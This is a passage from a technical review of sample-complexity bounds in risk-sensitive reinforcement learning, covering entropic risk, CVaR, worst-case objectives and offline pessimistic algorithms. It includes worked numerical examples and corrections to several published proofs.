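The stopping rule compares the certificate with Z itself. The agent stops when

certificate ≤ (1 − exp(−βε)) × optimistic estimate of Z at the start.

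Suppose β = 1, H = 10 and ε = 0.1. If the best policy's return is close to 10 in every episode, Z is about 0.000045, and the certificate has to fall to about 0.000004. If the best policy's return is close to 0, Z is close to 1 and a certificate of 0.095 is enough. A rule with one fixed threshold would have to use the smaller value for every MDP.

The proof also has to add up the errors from all H steps. Under a fixed policy, the variance of exp(−β × total reward) at each state equals exp(−2βr) times the sum of the variance of the next state's Z and the average variance that remains after that. Applying this recursively shows that the variances at the separate steps add up to the variance for the whole episode. The proof applies the Bhatia–Davis inequality once, to the total reward, and gets a factor of about exp(βG). Risk-neutral theory saves a factor of H in the same way.

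For small ε, the number of episodes is at most of order

SAH · (exp(βG) − 1)² / (exp(βG) β²ε²),

up to logarithms, which matches their lower bound. A version that never stops has a regret of about

(1/β) · √(exp(βG) · SAHK),

so the exponential factor in regret falls from exp(βH) to at most exp(βH/2).

| Regret bound | Exponential factor | At β = 0.1, H = 10 | At β = 1, H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
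| Fei and colleagues, 2020 | exp(3βH²) | 10¹³ | 10¹³⁰ |
| Fei and colleagues, 2021 | exp(βH) | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| Essakine and Vernade, 2026 | exp(βH/2) | 1.6 | 148 |

For recursive mean-variance and CVaR, learning online can be exponentially harder than learning with a simulator, because the opponent's changes multiply from step to step. For entropic risk, the opponent can multiply the probability of an episode by at most exp(βG), however many steps the episode has. Essakine and Vernade express the same idea through the variance of exp(−β × total reward) divided by its squared mean. This ratio equals the chi-squared divergence between the opponent's distribution of episodes and the real one, which is another measure of how much the two differ.

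Using the maximal achievable total reward G in place of the horizon can make the exponential factor much smaller. If the only reward in a ten-step episode is a possible 1 at the end, G is 1, and at β = 1 the factor exp(βG) is 2.7, whereas exp(10β) is 22,000. The algorithm doesn't need to know G in advance. Even G can overstate the difficulty, because adding a constant to every total reward makes the problem no harder. An MDP whose total reward is either 9 or 10 is as easy in this respect as one whose total reward is either 0 or 1.

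The guarantee gives growth rates, but its values are far too large to use as sample sizes. The theorem requires ε to be at most 2/(βHS), which is 0.002 for 100 states at β = 1 and H = 10, and its constant exceeds 10²⁵. The lower-order terms also contain exp(βH), regardless of G. With 5 actions and G = H, the leading term of the regret bound becomes the largest only after about a trillion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a risk-averse agent, replacing H with G in the lower-order terms looks possible, since Z is never below exp(−βG).

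The experiments use an MDP with eight states, in which the agent can walk safely to a goal or try shortcuts that may end in a pit. In 15 runs per setting, the number of episodes before stopping grew roughly exponentially with both the risk parameter and the horizon. The regret version did better than every earlier algorithm in the comparison. However, every reported setting has a positive β, which makes the agent risk-seeking in the paper's convention, so the experiments don't test the risk-averse formulas.

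### Closing the gap for discounted problems

Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, removed the extra exponential for discounted MDPs with a simulator in October 2026. They kept the algorithm of Mortensen and Talebi and changed only the analysis, replacing Hoeffding's inequality with Bernstein's and the Bhatia–Davis bound. For small ε, value learning takes at most about

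SA · H² exp(βH) / (β²ε²)

samples, and policy learning takes up to min(S, H²) times as many. The minimum comes from two alternative proofs. One controls the error for every possible policy at once, which costs a factor of about S. The other uses the general bound on the loss from acting on slightly wrong values, which costs H².

The new bound has a constant 16 times as large, so the improvement depends on βH. For 100 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the full formulas for value learning give:

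| β | Earlier bound | New bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 240 million | 1.4 billion |
| 1 | 390 trillion | 280 billion |

The new bound is smaller when βH exceeds log 16, or about 2.8. Both bounds hold for the same algorithm, so the smaller one always applies.

A gap of H² remains between the upper and lower bounds for value learning, and of H² · min(S, H²) for policy learning. With H = 10 and 100 states, these factors are 100 and 10,000. Essakine and Vernade's argument can't simply be carried over to close them, because discounting changes the exponential Bellman equation. For a fixed action it becomes

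Z(s) = exp(−βr) · (E[Z(s′)])^γ.

The power γ makes the equation nonlinear in the transition probabilities, and the variances at separate steps no longer add together. Bahrami and colleagues instead bound the error of one step and multiply it by the horizon, which gives the factor H² after squaring. As β tends to zero, their value-learning bound becomes SA · H⁴/ε², still a factor of H above the risk-neutral optimum.

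The lower bound may also be too weak because its MDPs contain a single random transition, so errors at different steps can't accumulate. The best risk-neutral lower bound uses a richer construction, but Mortensen and Talebi point out that the entropic values in that construction have no explicit formula, which makes it hard to choose the right probabilities.

### How much risk aversion is affordable

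Whether the exponential matters in practice depends on βH. The table shows what different values of β mean for totals between 0 and 10. The last column gives the leading factor in Essakine and Vernade's bounds, relative to a risk-neutral agent, when G = H = 10.

| β | Value of a coin toss between 0 and 10 | Value of 10 with a 1% risk of 0 | exp(βH) | Samples relative to risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
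| 0.1 | 3.80 | 9.83 | 2.7 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 1.37 | 8.19 | 148 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 4.60 | 22,000 | 220 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 2.30 | 485 million | 1.2 million |

At β = 0.1, the agent gives up 1.2 of the coin toss's average of 5 to avoid risk, and it needs less than 10% more data. At β = 1, it prefers a sure 0.7 to an even chance of 10. With such strong aversion, events with a probability of one in 22,000 matter, and the agent needs a correspondingly large sample to assess them.

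The choice of β also has to fit the scale of the rewards. Mortensen and Talebi note that multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as multiplying β by that constant. If a programmer rescales rewards from between 0 and 1 to between 0 and 100 and leaves β unchanged, a moderately cautious agent becomes extremely cautious and, in the worst case, exponentially harder to train.

Some MDPs are easier than the worst case that the bounds cover. Mortensen and Talebi tested their algorithm on RiverSwim, a standard problem in which the agent can take a small reward nearby or swim against a current towards a large one. They used 8 states, γ = 0.95 and at most 100 samples per state–action pair, and averaged over 1,000 runs. At β = 1, exp(βH) is about 485 million, so the worst-case bounds give no guarantee with so few samples. The policies still improved with more data, but the agent needed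 more samples as β rose, with a large difference even between β = 1 and β = 1.25.

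## Guaranteeing the worst outcome: when no number of samples suffices

The number of samples needed to learn under CVaR or entropic risk is finite for every fixed τ and β, but it grows without limit as τ shrinks or β rises. In these limits, both measures approach the worst-case value. Mortensen and Talebi prove that no fixed number of samples is enough for any algorithm to guarantee a given accuracy for the worst-case value on all MDPs.

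The theorem covers every OCE, apart from the mean, whose utility function is minus infinity for some debts, provided the horizon is long enough for those debts to arise. For example, a utility that is minus infinity only for debts above 100 causes no difficulty at γ = 0.9, because values then differ by at most 10. Value iteration on an estimated model can learn OCEs whose utility is finite everywhere, so the two results together determine exactly which OCEs are learnable.

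The mean is an exception because one of the utilities whose OCE is the mean counts every surplus at face value and forbids every debt. An agent with this utility can set η to the smallest possible outcome. It then has no debt and its surplus counts in full, so the OCE is the mean. With any other utility in the theorem, a large surplus counts for less than its face value, so an agent that lowers η to avoid a forbidden debt loses some value.

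### A value that jumps

The proof reuses the single random transition from the lower bounds for other OCEs, with only one action. The start state gives no reward. It leads with probability p to a good state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and otherwise to a bad state that never gives a reward. At γ = 0.9 the good state has value 10, so if p = 1 the start state has value 0.9 × 10 = 9. For any p below 1, its worst-case value is 0. Lowering p from 1 to 0.999999 therefore reduces the worst-case value from 9 to 0 but reduces the mean by only 0.000009.

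No estimate is less than 4.5 away from both 9 and 0. For any ε below 4.5, the learner therefore has to find out whether failure is possible. If p = 1, every draw leads to the good state. If p is slightly lower, all N draws still do so with probability p^N, and the learner then has exactly the data it would have had at p = 1. A learner that keeps its promise at p = 1 answers close to 9 on such data with probability at least 1 − δ. When p is below 1, it is therefore wrong with probability at least p^N(1 − δ), which is at least p^N/2 if δ is below 1/2. This exceeds δ whenever

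N < log(1/(2δ)) / log(1/p).

With δ = 0.05, about 23,000 samples are not enough when p = 0.9999, and about 2.3 million are not enough when p = 0.999999. For any number of samples, some p closer to 1 makes that number too small.

Letting the learner decide when to stop doesn't help. If p = 1, it must eventually stop after a long run of successes, and the same run is almost certain when p is close enough to 1.

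The theorem doesn't rule out learning on any particular MDP. A learner that always reports the worst outcome it has seen is right from the first draw if p = 1, and from the first failure onwards if p is lower. It is eventually right in both cases, but the samples don't always show whether it is right yet.

### Choosing an action, and static objectives

An agent may not need accurate values to act well, so Mortensen and Talebi prove a separate theorem for policy learning. The start state now has two actions. One always leads to the good state, and the other fails to do so with probability 1 − p. The safe action is the first in one MDP and the second in another. The worst-case value is 9 for the safe action and 0 for the risky one.

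If all N draws are successes, the data look the same in both MDPs, so any learning rule picks the risky action with probability at least 1/2 in one of them. Such a sample has probability at least p^N in each MDP. The chance of a wrong choice is therefore again at least p^N/2, and the sample sizes above are too small here as well.

Mortensen and Talebi note that the result extends easily to static objectives. These MDPs contain a single random transition, so the total discounted reward is either 9 or 0. Applying the worst-case value once to this total gives the same jump. Tracking a budget doesn't help because the agent has collected no reward when it makes its only decision.

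### A utility that looks ordinary

The theorem also applies to utilities that seem much less extreme than the worst-case value, such as u(t) = log(1 + t), which is smooth, increasing and concave, with u(0) = 0 and a slope of 1 at 0. This utility tends to minus infinity as t approaches −1, so it rules out any debt of 1 or more.

Suppose the next state is worth 10 on success and 0 on failure. If failure is impossible, the agent sets η = 10 and the OCE is 10. If failure has any positive probability, η must stay below 1. The agent can count almost 1 at face value, and the remaining surplus of about 9 counts as log 10, about 2.3. The OCE is therefore at most about 3.3, however unlikely the failure.

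| Probability of failure | Mean | CVaR at τ = 0.05 | Entropic risk at β = 1 | Logarithmic utility | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.90 | 8.00 | 4.60 | 3.22 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 10.00 | 9.98 | 8.84 | 3.30 | 0 |
| 0.000001 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 9.98 | 3.30 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The mean, CVaR and entropic risk approach 10 as failure becomes less likely. The other two measures reach 10 only when failure is impossible.

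If a utility forbids debts above ξ, the value of the start state falls by γ(H − ξ − u(H − ξ)) as soon as failure becomes possible. The published proof gives the drop as γ(H − ξ). This is correct for the worst-case value, where a surplus adds no value, but for the logarithmic utility at γ = 0.9 it gives 8.1 instead of the correct 6.0. The theorem still holds because the correct drop is also positive.

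A designer could make the logarithmic utility learnable by extending it as a straight line beyond a debt of 0.99, where its slope is 100. The utility of a debt of 10 is then about −906, and the general sample bound is about 8,200 times the bound for the mean, ignoring logarithms. The OCE is still 3.22 at a failure probability of 0.01, but at 0.001 it is 9.1, compared with 3.29 for the true logarithm. The modified utility is learnable because it no longer makes very rare failures unacceptable.

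### When no possible transition is too rare

The proof uses hard MDPs with ever rarer failures. If the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least p_min, the designer can rule these MDPs out. With p_min = 0.01, the chance that N draws miss a given bad transition is at most 0.99^N, which falls below 5% at 299 draws.

Deng and colleagues extend this argument to a whole MDP with a simulator. Their algorithm solves

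V(s) = the largest value over actions a of r(s, a) + γ × the smallest V(s′) among the next states observed.

If the sample contains the worst next state of every state–action pair, the solution is exact. This takes at most about

(SA / p_min) · (1 + log(SA/δ))

samples, and they prove that no algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors.

For 100 states, 5 actions, p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 920 draws per state-action pair are enough, or 460,000 in total. Neither ε nor the horizon affects this number. With ε = 1, the risk-neutral formula gives a similar 500,000 at γ = 0.9, but 500 million at γ = 0.99. Under this assumption, guaranteeing the worst outcome can take far fewer samples than estimating the average.

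Finding the worst-case value takes fewer samples because it depends only on which transitions are possible. A designer who already knows them, for example from the rules of a game, needs no samples. The same applies to recursive CVaR when τ is at most p_min, since the worst next state then makes up the whole tail and CVaR equals the worst-case value.

In *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) find a similar threshold for robust MDPs. The adversary can change the transition probabilities as long as the relative entropy stays within a limit, as in EVaR. Moving all the probability to a next state that had probability p gives a relative entropy of log(1/p). Once the limit reaches log(1/p_min), or 4.6 for p_min = 0.01, the adversary can always force the worst next state. SA/p_min samples are then again necessary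 and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors.

Below that threshold, one of their lower bounds still contains 1/p_min. Rare transitions matter so much here because they can greatly lower a risk measure such as EVaR. At τ = 0.05, a reward of 10 with a one-in-a-million chance of 0 has an EVaR of only 7.4. EVaR approaches 10 continuously as the chance of 0 shrinks, but it is still only 8 when that chance is one in 39 million. Without a known p_min, a learner needs about 90 million draws to guarantee an error below 1 with 95% confidence.

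All these guarantees hold only if the assumed minimum is correct. If the designer assumes 0.01 and the true probability of a failure is 0.001, then 300 draws miss it with probability 0.74. A sample without failures can't confirm the assumption, because it would usually miss a failure rarer than the minimum too. But it does limit how probable failure can be. After 3,000 draws without a failure, the learner can be 95% confident that the probability of failure is below 0.001. For a reward of 10 or 0, the CVaR at τ = 0.05 is then at least 9.8, but the worst-case value may still be 0.

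### Worst Path reinforcement learning

Du and colleagues study the worst-case value online and call the problem Worst Path RL. The agent looks for the policy with the largest minimum total reward over an H-step episode. Their algorithm, MaxWP, also plans with the worst next state it has observed for each action. It follows the best resulting policy for one episode, adds the new transitions to its data, and plans again.

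MaxWP needs no exploration bonus because its estimates are already optimistic. A next state the agent has not yet seen can only make an estimate too high. If an action looks too good, the agent keeps choosing it until it sees the bad transition, and the estimate drops. Estimates never rise, so once they are correct for the states an optimal policy can reach, and every inferior action in those states looks worse than the best one, the agent follows an optimal policy in all later episodes.

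The total regret therefore stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the number of episodes K. Up to constants, it is at most

the sum over state–action pairs of H · log(SA/δ) / (v · p),

where v is the smallest positive probability with which any policy reaches the pair during an episode, and p is the smallest probability of any possible transition from it. In the helicopter example, v · p is 0.01 for the crash, so the agent sees its first one after 100 episodes on average.

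Du and colleagues show that the limit can be very large by proving a lower bound with a chain of unlikely transitions, like the one they use for CVaR. In the last state, a good action always leads to a state that gives a reward of 0.8 per step, while a bad action sometimes leads to one that gives 0.2. Any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than K on every MDP must observe the transition to the low-reward state at least once. With five states and all the small probabilities equal to 0.1, this takes 100,000 episodes on average.

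The bound counts a loss of 0.6(H − 5) for each of these episodes. In the published example, however, the first state can also lead directly to the state with reward 0.2. This lowers the value of the good policy too, so the loss is only 0.8 per episode. Redirecting that transition to a better state restores the stated bound.

Regret can be bounded by a constant on each MDP without contradicting the impossibility theorem, because no single constant works for all MDPs. Suppose an agent chooses in each episode between a sure reward of 0.5 and a risky action that gives a reward of 1, except that in one of two possible MDPs it gives 0 with a tiny probability. If that probability is far below 1/K, the agent will probably never see a failure in K episodes. Each episode adds 0.5 to the regret if the agent avoids the risky action when failure is impossible, or chooses it when failure is possible. For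 every K, the regret is therefore at least about K/4 in one of the two cases.

MaxWP doesn't require v or p, but without them it can't determine when it has finished learning. Du and colleagues leave stopping and returning a good policy to future work because they see no way to build confidence intervals for a minimum.

### The same obstacle without risk aversion

A similar jump occurs for a risk-neutral agent if its task has no time limit. Researchers often specify such tasks in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for requirements such as "never enter the bad state". If an agent fails with the same probability q at every step, its chance of never failing is 1 when q = 0 and 0 for any q > 0.

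*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behaviour for all safety requirements of this kind using a number of samples that does not depend on the transition probabilities. Discounting removes the problem for average rewards because failures in the distant future hardly matter. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) shows that a more general form of continuity is also enough.

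The remedies resemble those for the worst-case value. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) states that declaring a minimum transition probability makes a guarantee possible again. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) describes earlier methods that rely on such a minimum, and one method that requires the designer to know which transitions are possible.

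*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) gives up the fixed number of samples instead. Its algorithm is for tasks in which the agent must reach a target state, and it refines its estimates of the unknown parameters in stages. The policies become optimal in the limit, but there is no set time by which the agent can be sure that they are optimal.

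## Learning from a fixed dataset

An agent with a fixed dataset can't collect rare outcomes missing from its data. In the earlier bandit example, if fifty draws of the 0.98/0.02 lottery contain no zero, the lottery looks better than a sure 0.85, although its CVaR at τ = 0.05 is only 0.6. An online agent that makes this mistake keeps drawing the lottery until zeros appear and its estimate falls, but an offline agent never gets that correction while it learns, and its policy may stay in use for years.

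### Coverage

How much an algorithm can learn from a dataset depends on the policy that generated the data. The usual measure is the coverage coefficient C*. Each step, state and action has a ratio, which is how often the best policy visits that state and takes that action at that step, divided by how often the data-collecting policy does. C* is the largest of these ratios, so a smaller C* means better coverage.

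C* is 1 if the best policy generated the data, and 20 if doctors gave the best treatment to one patient in 20. The ratios multiply over a sequence of decisions. If reaching a state takes ten correct choices in a row and the data-collecting policy makes each with probability 1/2, the best policy reaches that state 1,024 times as often. C* is infinite if the data-collecting policy never takes an action that the best policy takes. Missing data on other actions doesn't affect C*.

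### Pessimism

Plug-in estimates of an OCE tend to be too high, and an agent that picks the highest estimate favours actions whose estimates have large errors. The optimism that helps an online agent makes this worse. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an offline agent with inflated estimates confidently chooses actions about which the data contain little information. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) proposes pessimistic value iteration, which reverses the sign of the exploration bonus to make it a penalty that is large where data are scarce.

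Suppose the records contain 10,000 uses of the sure option and 50 draws of the lottery, and none of the lottery draws paid zero. The agent subtracts a penalty from each option's estimated value, using the general OCE margin from the bandit problem at 95% confidence. The sure option is then worth 0.85 − 0.27 = 0.58. The lottery's penalty is 3.84, which would put its value below 0, the lowest possible reward. Its value is therefore set to 0, so the agent takes the sure option.

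The penalty stops the agent from relying on an action whose bad outcomes may be missing from the data. It doesn't recover the missing zeros, and it can also exclude a good action. With 50 records of the sure option and 100,000 of the lottery, the sure option's penalized value is 0 and the lottery's is about 0.6 − 0.09 = 0.51, so the agent picks the lottery. C* is about 2,000 here because the sure option, which is the best action, appears in only one record in 2,001.

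### Two pessimistic algorithms

Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the budget-based online methods, apply pessimism to both the recursive and the static OCE. Their dataset has K episodes of H steps, with fixed but unknown rewards between 0 and 1. For the recursive objective, their algorithm DOCE-PVI works as follows:

1. It estimates each action's reward and next-state probabilities from the records, separately for every step.
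2. Working backwards from the last step, it adds the estimated reward to the OCE of the next state's estimated value.
3. It subtracts the penalty and moves the result into the range of possible values.
4. In each state, it picks the action with the highest result.

At step h, the penalty for an action with n records is

(1 + [u(H − h) − u(−(H − h))] · √(2 log(SAHK/δ))) / √n.

The square bracket is the range of the utility over all possible debts and surpluses, and the 1 allows for the unknown reward. An action with no records gets the lowest value, 0.

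For the static objective, SOCE-PVI uses the budget-augmented MDP. It starts from the final value u(−b) and works backwards over a grid of budgets. For each state, action and budget b, it subtracts the estimated reward from b, averages the estimated values of the next states at the new budget, and subtracts a penalty of

2HL_u · √(2 log(SAHK/δ)/n),

where L_u is the steepest slope of u between −H and H. Finally, it chooses the starting budget with the highest sum of budget and estimated value. The penalty is the same for every budget.

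### The error bounds and the steepness of u

Up to constants and logarithms, Wang and colleagues state that the recursive value of the learned policy falls short of the optimum by at most

the sum over steps h of [1 + u(H − h) − u(−(H − h))] · √(C*S/K).

For the static objective, the bound is

H² L_u · √(C*S/K) + (1 + L_u)ς,

where ς is the spacing of the budget grid. With CVaR at τ = 0.05 and a spacing of 0.01, the last term is 0.21. It covers only the rounding of the starting budget, so the rewards themselves must be multiples of the spacing.

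The square root comes from the penalties along the best policy's path. If the best policy visits a state with probability d, the data contain at least about Kd/C* records of its action there, so the penalty is proportional to √(C*/(Kd)). Weighting this by d and summing over S states gives at most √(C*S/K). This calculation assumes one best action per state. The best static policy may use several, depending on the budget, so S should be replaced by the number of state–action pairs it uses, which can be as large as SA.

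The table gives the factor in front of the square root for H = 10.

| Risk measure | Steepest slope L_u | Recursive factor, as stated | Static factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 11 | 202 | 1,100 |
| CVaR at τ = 0.05 | 20 | 910 | 2,000 |
| Entropic risk at β = 1 | 22,000 | 12,800 | 2.2 million |

The number of episodes grows with the square of the factor. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with 100 states and C* = 2, reaching an error of 1 takes 2 million episodes for the mean and 800 million for static CVaR.

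The static factors are larger partly because the analysis multiplies the steepest slope by the whole horizon. The values at any given budget span at most |u(−H)|, and using this range instead would reduce the static factor to 600 for mean-variance and 220,000 for entropic risk.

A variance-based penalty could reduce the factors further. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), a review of risk-neutral methods, calls range-based penalties overly pessimistic. For CVaR, the variance argument for a single decision replaces a factor of 1/τ with 1/√τ.

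### Recursive risk needs coverage of unlikely states

The recursive bound is correct for the mean but not for every OCE. Its proof adds up errors over the steps by using the claim that if the estimated values of the next states are too low, the OCE is too low by at most the average error. Suppose every next state is worth 1, but one that occurs with probability τ is estimated at 0. The average error is τ, yet the CVaR drops from 1 to 0.

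An example shows that the bound fails, not only its proof. Let H = 20 and τ = 0.05, and take a chain of 15 transitions. Each leads to the next state in the chain with probability 0.05, and otherwise to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step until the end. In the last state of the chain, one action gives a reward of 1 in each of the four remaining steps and the other gives no reward. As in the earlier chain for CVaR, only the last state affects the recursive CVaR at the start, which is 4 or 0 depending on the action chosen there.

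If the data-collecting policy makes the choice by coin toss, C* is only 2. With 20 states and a trillion episodes, the error should be at most about 0.4 at 95% confidence according to the bound, even with its constants and logarithms included. But the chance that the data contain at least one visit to the last state is about 3 in 100 million. The learner therefore has to guess, and a wrong guess gives an error of 4.

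A correct proof weights the errors by the imagined opponent's altered probabilities, as in the online analysis. This multiplies the term for step h by √W_h, where W_h is the product of slopes up to that step. For CVaR at τ = 0.05 and H = 10, the factor in the bound rises from 910 to about 6 million. The static bound avoids this increase because errors in the budget-augmented MDP add up as ordinary averages.

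A smaller gap is that the proof shows the estimated OCE isn't much too low, whereas pessimism requires that it isn't much too high. Checking a grid of splits, as in the simulator proof, closes this gap and adds only a logarithm.

Results for discounted entropic risk use stronger coverage conditions. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, report that a 2024 method by Runyu Zhang and colleagues requires the data to cover the states that any policy could reach under altered transition probabilities. Their own algorithm, ERM-VI-LCB, also runs pessimistic value iteration. For small ε, it needs at most about

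(SC / d_min) · H² · (exp(βH) + exp(−βH) − 2) / (β²ε²)

observed transitions. C is a variant of C* that caps the best policy's visit frequencies at 1/S, and d_min is the smallest discounted share of time that the best policy spends in any state. This share is at most 1/S, so with 100 states it multiplies the bound by at least 100. If the best policy never visits some state, the bound is infinite.

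The exponential appears only once, whereas the earlier result has exp(2βH), because the penalty uses Bernstein's inequality. The penalty is still very large. At β = 1 and γ = 0.9, with 100 states, 5 actions, δ = 0.05 and a billion transitions in total, an action needs about 870,000 records before its penalty falls below the largest possible return of 10.

### Linear function approximation

When there are very many states, most appear in the data once or never, so Wang and colleagues also assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features of the state and action. For a fixed split η, the average of u(V(s′) − η) is then linear in the features too. The recursive algorithm estimates this average by ridge regression, a form of least squares that discourages large coefficients, without having to estimate the transition probabilities. It then maximises over η.

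The penalty is proportional to √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where φ is the feature vector of the state and action, and Λ adds up φφᵀ over the records. It is large when φ points in a direction that few records share. The error bound adds up these penalties along the best policy's path, multiplied by d and by 1 + (H − h)L_u for the recursive objective or HL_u for the static one. The number of states no longer appears in the bound, but in a small MDP with a separate feature for each state–action pair, the bound is SA times as large as the direct one.

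The recursive version relies on the same incorrect averaging step. The static version has a different problem because its next budget depends on the reward, which depends on the action. The average value at the next budget is therefore not generally linear in the original features. The appendix's solution is to model the next state and reward jointly, which requires d² features.

### A lower bound without rare disasters

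Wang and colleagues also state a lower bound for both objectives. On some MDP, the error of any algorithm is at least of order

[u(ρH − b*) − u(−b*)] · √(C*SH/K),

where ρ is a free parameter between 0 and 1, and b* is the best split for a lottery that pays ρH with probability 1/(2H) and otherwise 0. Bahrami and colleagues find this bound hard to interpret because it depends on that split and the free parameter. Evaluating the bracket shows what it implies.

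For CVaR at τ = 0.1 and H = 10, the lottery gives zero reward with probability 0.95. Raising the split from 0 to b adds b to the objective but subtracts 0.95 × b/0.1 = 9.5b, so b* = 0. CVaR's utility ignores every surplus, so the bracket is 0, as it is for every τ below 0.95. The bound therefore guarantees only that the error can't be negative. The appendix confirms that this comes from the example itself. There, the right action raises the chance of reward from 1/(2H) to less than 1/H, so at least 90% of outcomes still give zero reward. The CVaR is 0 whichever action the agent takes, so a wrong choice doesn't lower it.

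For risk-averse entropic risk, the bracket is at most

(1/β) · 2H/(2H − 1),

which is 1.05 at β = 1 and H = 10. It doesn't grow exponentially with the horizon, and it shrinks as β rises. The paper's comparison with exponential bounds for entropic risk uses the utility (exp(|α|t) − 1)/|α|. That function is convex, so it describes a risk-seeking agent and falls outside the paper's own definition of an OCE.

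| Risk measure, H = 10 and ρ = 0.9 | Bracket in the lower bound |
|---|---|
| Mean | 9 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.55 |
| CVaR at τ = 0.05 | 0 |
| Entropic risk at β = 1 | 1.05 |

Where the bracket is positive, the theorem shows that the error must grow with √(C*S) and shrink no faster than 1/√K. In the table, the bound is largest for the mean, so the theorem doesn't show that risk aversion makes offline learning harder. The hard MDPs contain a rare success rather than a rare failure, and a risk-averse agent mostly ignores rare successes.

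CVaR is much harder to estimate when a failure has probability near τ. If the data are split evenly over S states and C* actions, each state-action pair has K/(C*S) records, and the one-decision calculation gives an error of about H√(C*S/(τK)).

For discounted entropic risk, Bahrami and colleagues prove a lower bound that does grow exponentially, for risk-averse and risk-seeking agents alike. For small ε, any algorithm needs at least about

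SC · H · (exp(βH) + exp(−βH) − 2) / (β²ε²)

transitions. With 100 states, C = 2, γ = 0.9, β = 1 and ε = 0.003, their explicit constants imply that 3.8 million are too few for a failure probability below 1/8. As β tends to zero, the bound becomes the risk-neutral rate SC·H³/ε². The gap to their upper bound is a factor of H/d_min, at least 1,000 for 100 states and H = 10.

### One risk measure for two kinds of uncertainty

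The algorithms above use an OCE to handle risk and a separate penalty to handle lack of data. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, use a recursive risk measure for both. Their method, 1R2R, trains several neural networks on the dataset to predict the next state. Where data are scarce, the networks' predictions tend to differ, so next states sampled from the whole group vary widely. A risk-averse agent avoids this variation just as it avoids randomness in the environment.

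1R2R generates short artificial trajectories. At each step it draws candidate next states from the networks, shifts probability towards those with low estimated value, and samples one. Under CVaR, it samples only from the worst fraction of candidates. A standard learning algorithm then trains the policy on a mixture of artificial and real transitions.

In a simplified case with normal distributions, the combined standard deviation is √(σ_A² + σ_E²), where σ_A comes from real randomness and σ_E from disagreement between the networks. CVaR at level 0.1 lowers the value by 1.75 times this amount, so σ_A = 0.3 and σ_E = 0.4 give a reduction of 0.88. This reduction protects the agent only if the networks disagree. If a rare failure is missing from many otherwise similar records, the networks may all predict that it can't happen.

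Most of the experiments measured static CVaR at level 0.1, because the authors saw no clear way to evaluate recursive risk. The table shows results averaged over five runs. In the currency task, the agent exchanges money at a random rate before a deadline. In the HIV task, it chooses drug doses whose effects vary. CODAC is an earlier risk-sensitive offline method, and RAMBO is a risk-neutral one.

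| Method | Currency: CVaR | Currency: mean | HIV: CVaR | HIV: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R with CVaR | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R without risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| 1R2R with one network | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |

In the currency task, risk aversion doubled the CVaR and reduced the mean by about a fifth. In the HIV task, it improved both, but a risk-neutral method did nearly as well, so that task provides little evidence about the value of a risk-sensitive objective.

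The evidence from simulated walking robots with random disturbances is weaker than the 1R2R paper's summary suggests. The paper describes 1R2R with CVaR as the best method on two of the three kinds of dataset, but it has the highest average CVaR on only three of the twelve datasets. All three were recorded while a policy was still in training. On data that included expert behaviour, risk-neutral methods often did much better. Every method was also tuned by its performance in the real environment, which a user with only a fixed dataset can't do.

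More recent experiments mostly concern CVaR. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) extends the static objective to weighted averages of CVaR at different levels and tests it both online and offline. In *RS-Diffuser* (2026), a generative model proposes plans, and an estimate of the whole return distribution steers it towards safer ones. The user can change the risk measure after training. On robot tasks with random penalties, the method had the best results in most settings, measured by the mean and by CVaR at level 0.1.

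*Value Flows* (2025) tests its method on a machine-replacement problem with 11 states. From 100,000 transitions generated by a random policy, the method learned the optimal policy for CVaR at level 0.1, while ordinary Q-learning learned the policy with the best mean. Episodes started in every state equally often, so the dataset contains thousands of transitions per state. The experiment therefore tests whether the method can optimise CVaR when data are plentiful, but not how well it works when the dataset lacks the rare outcomes.
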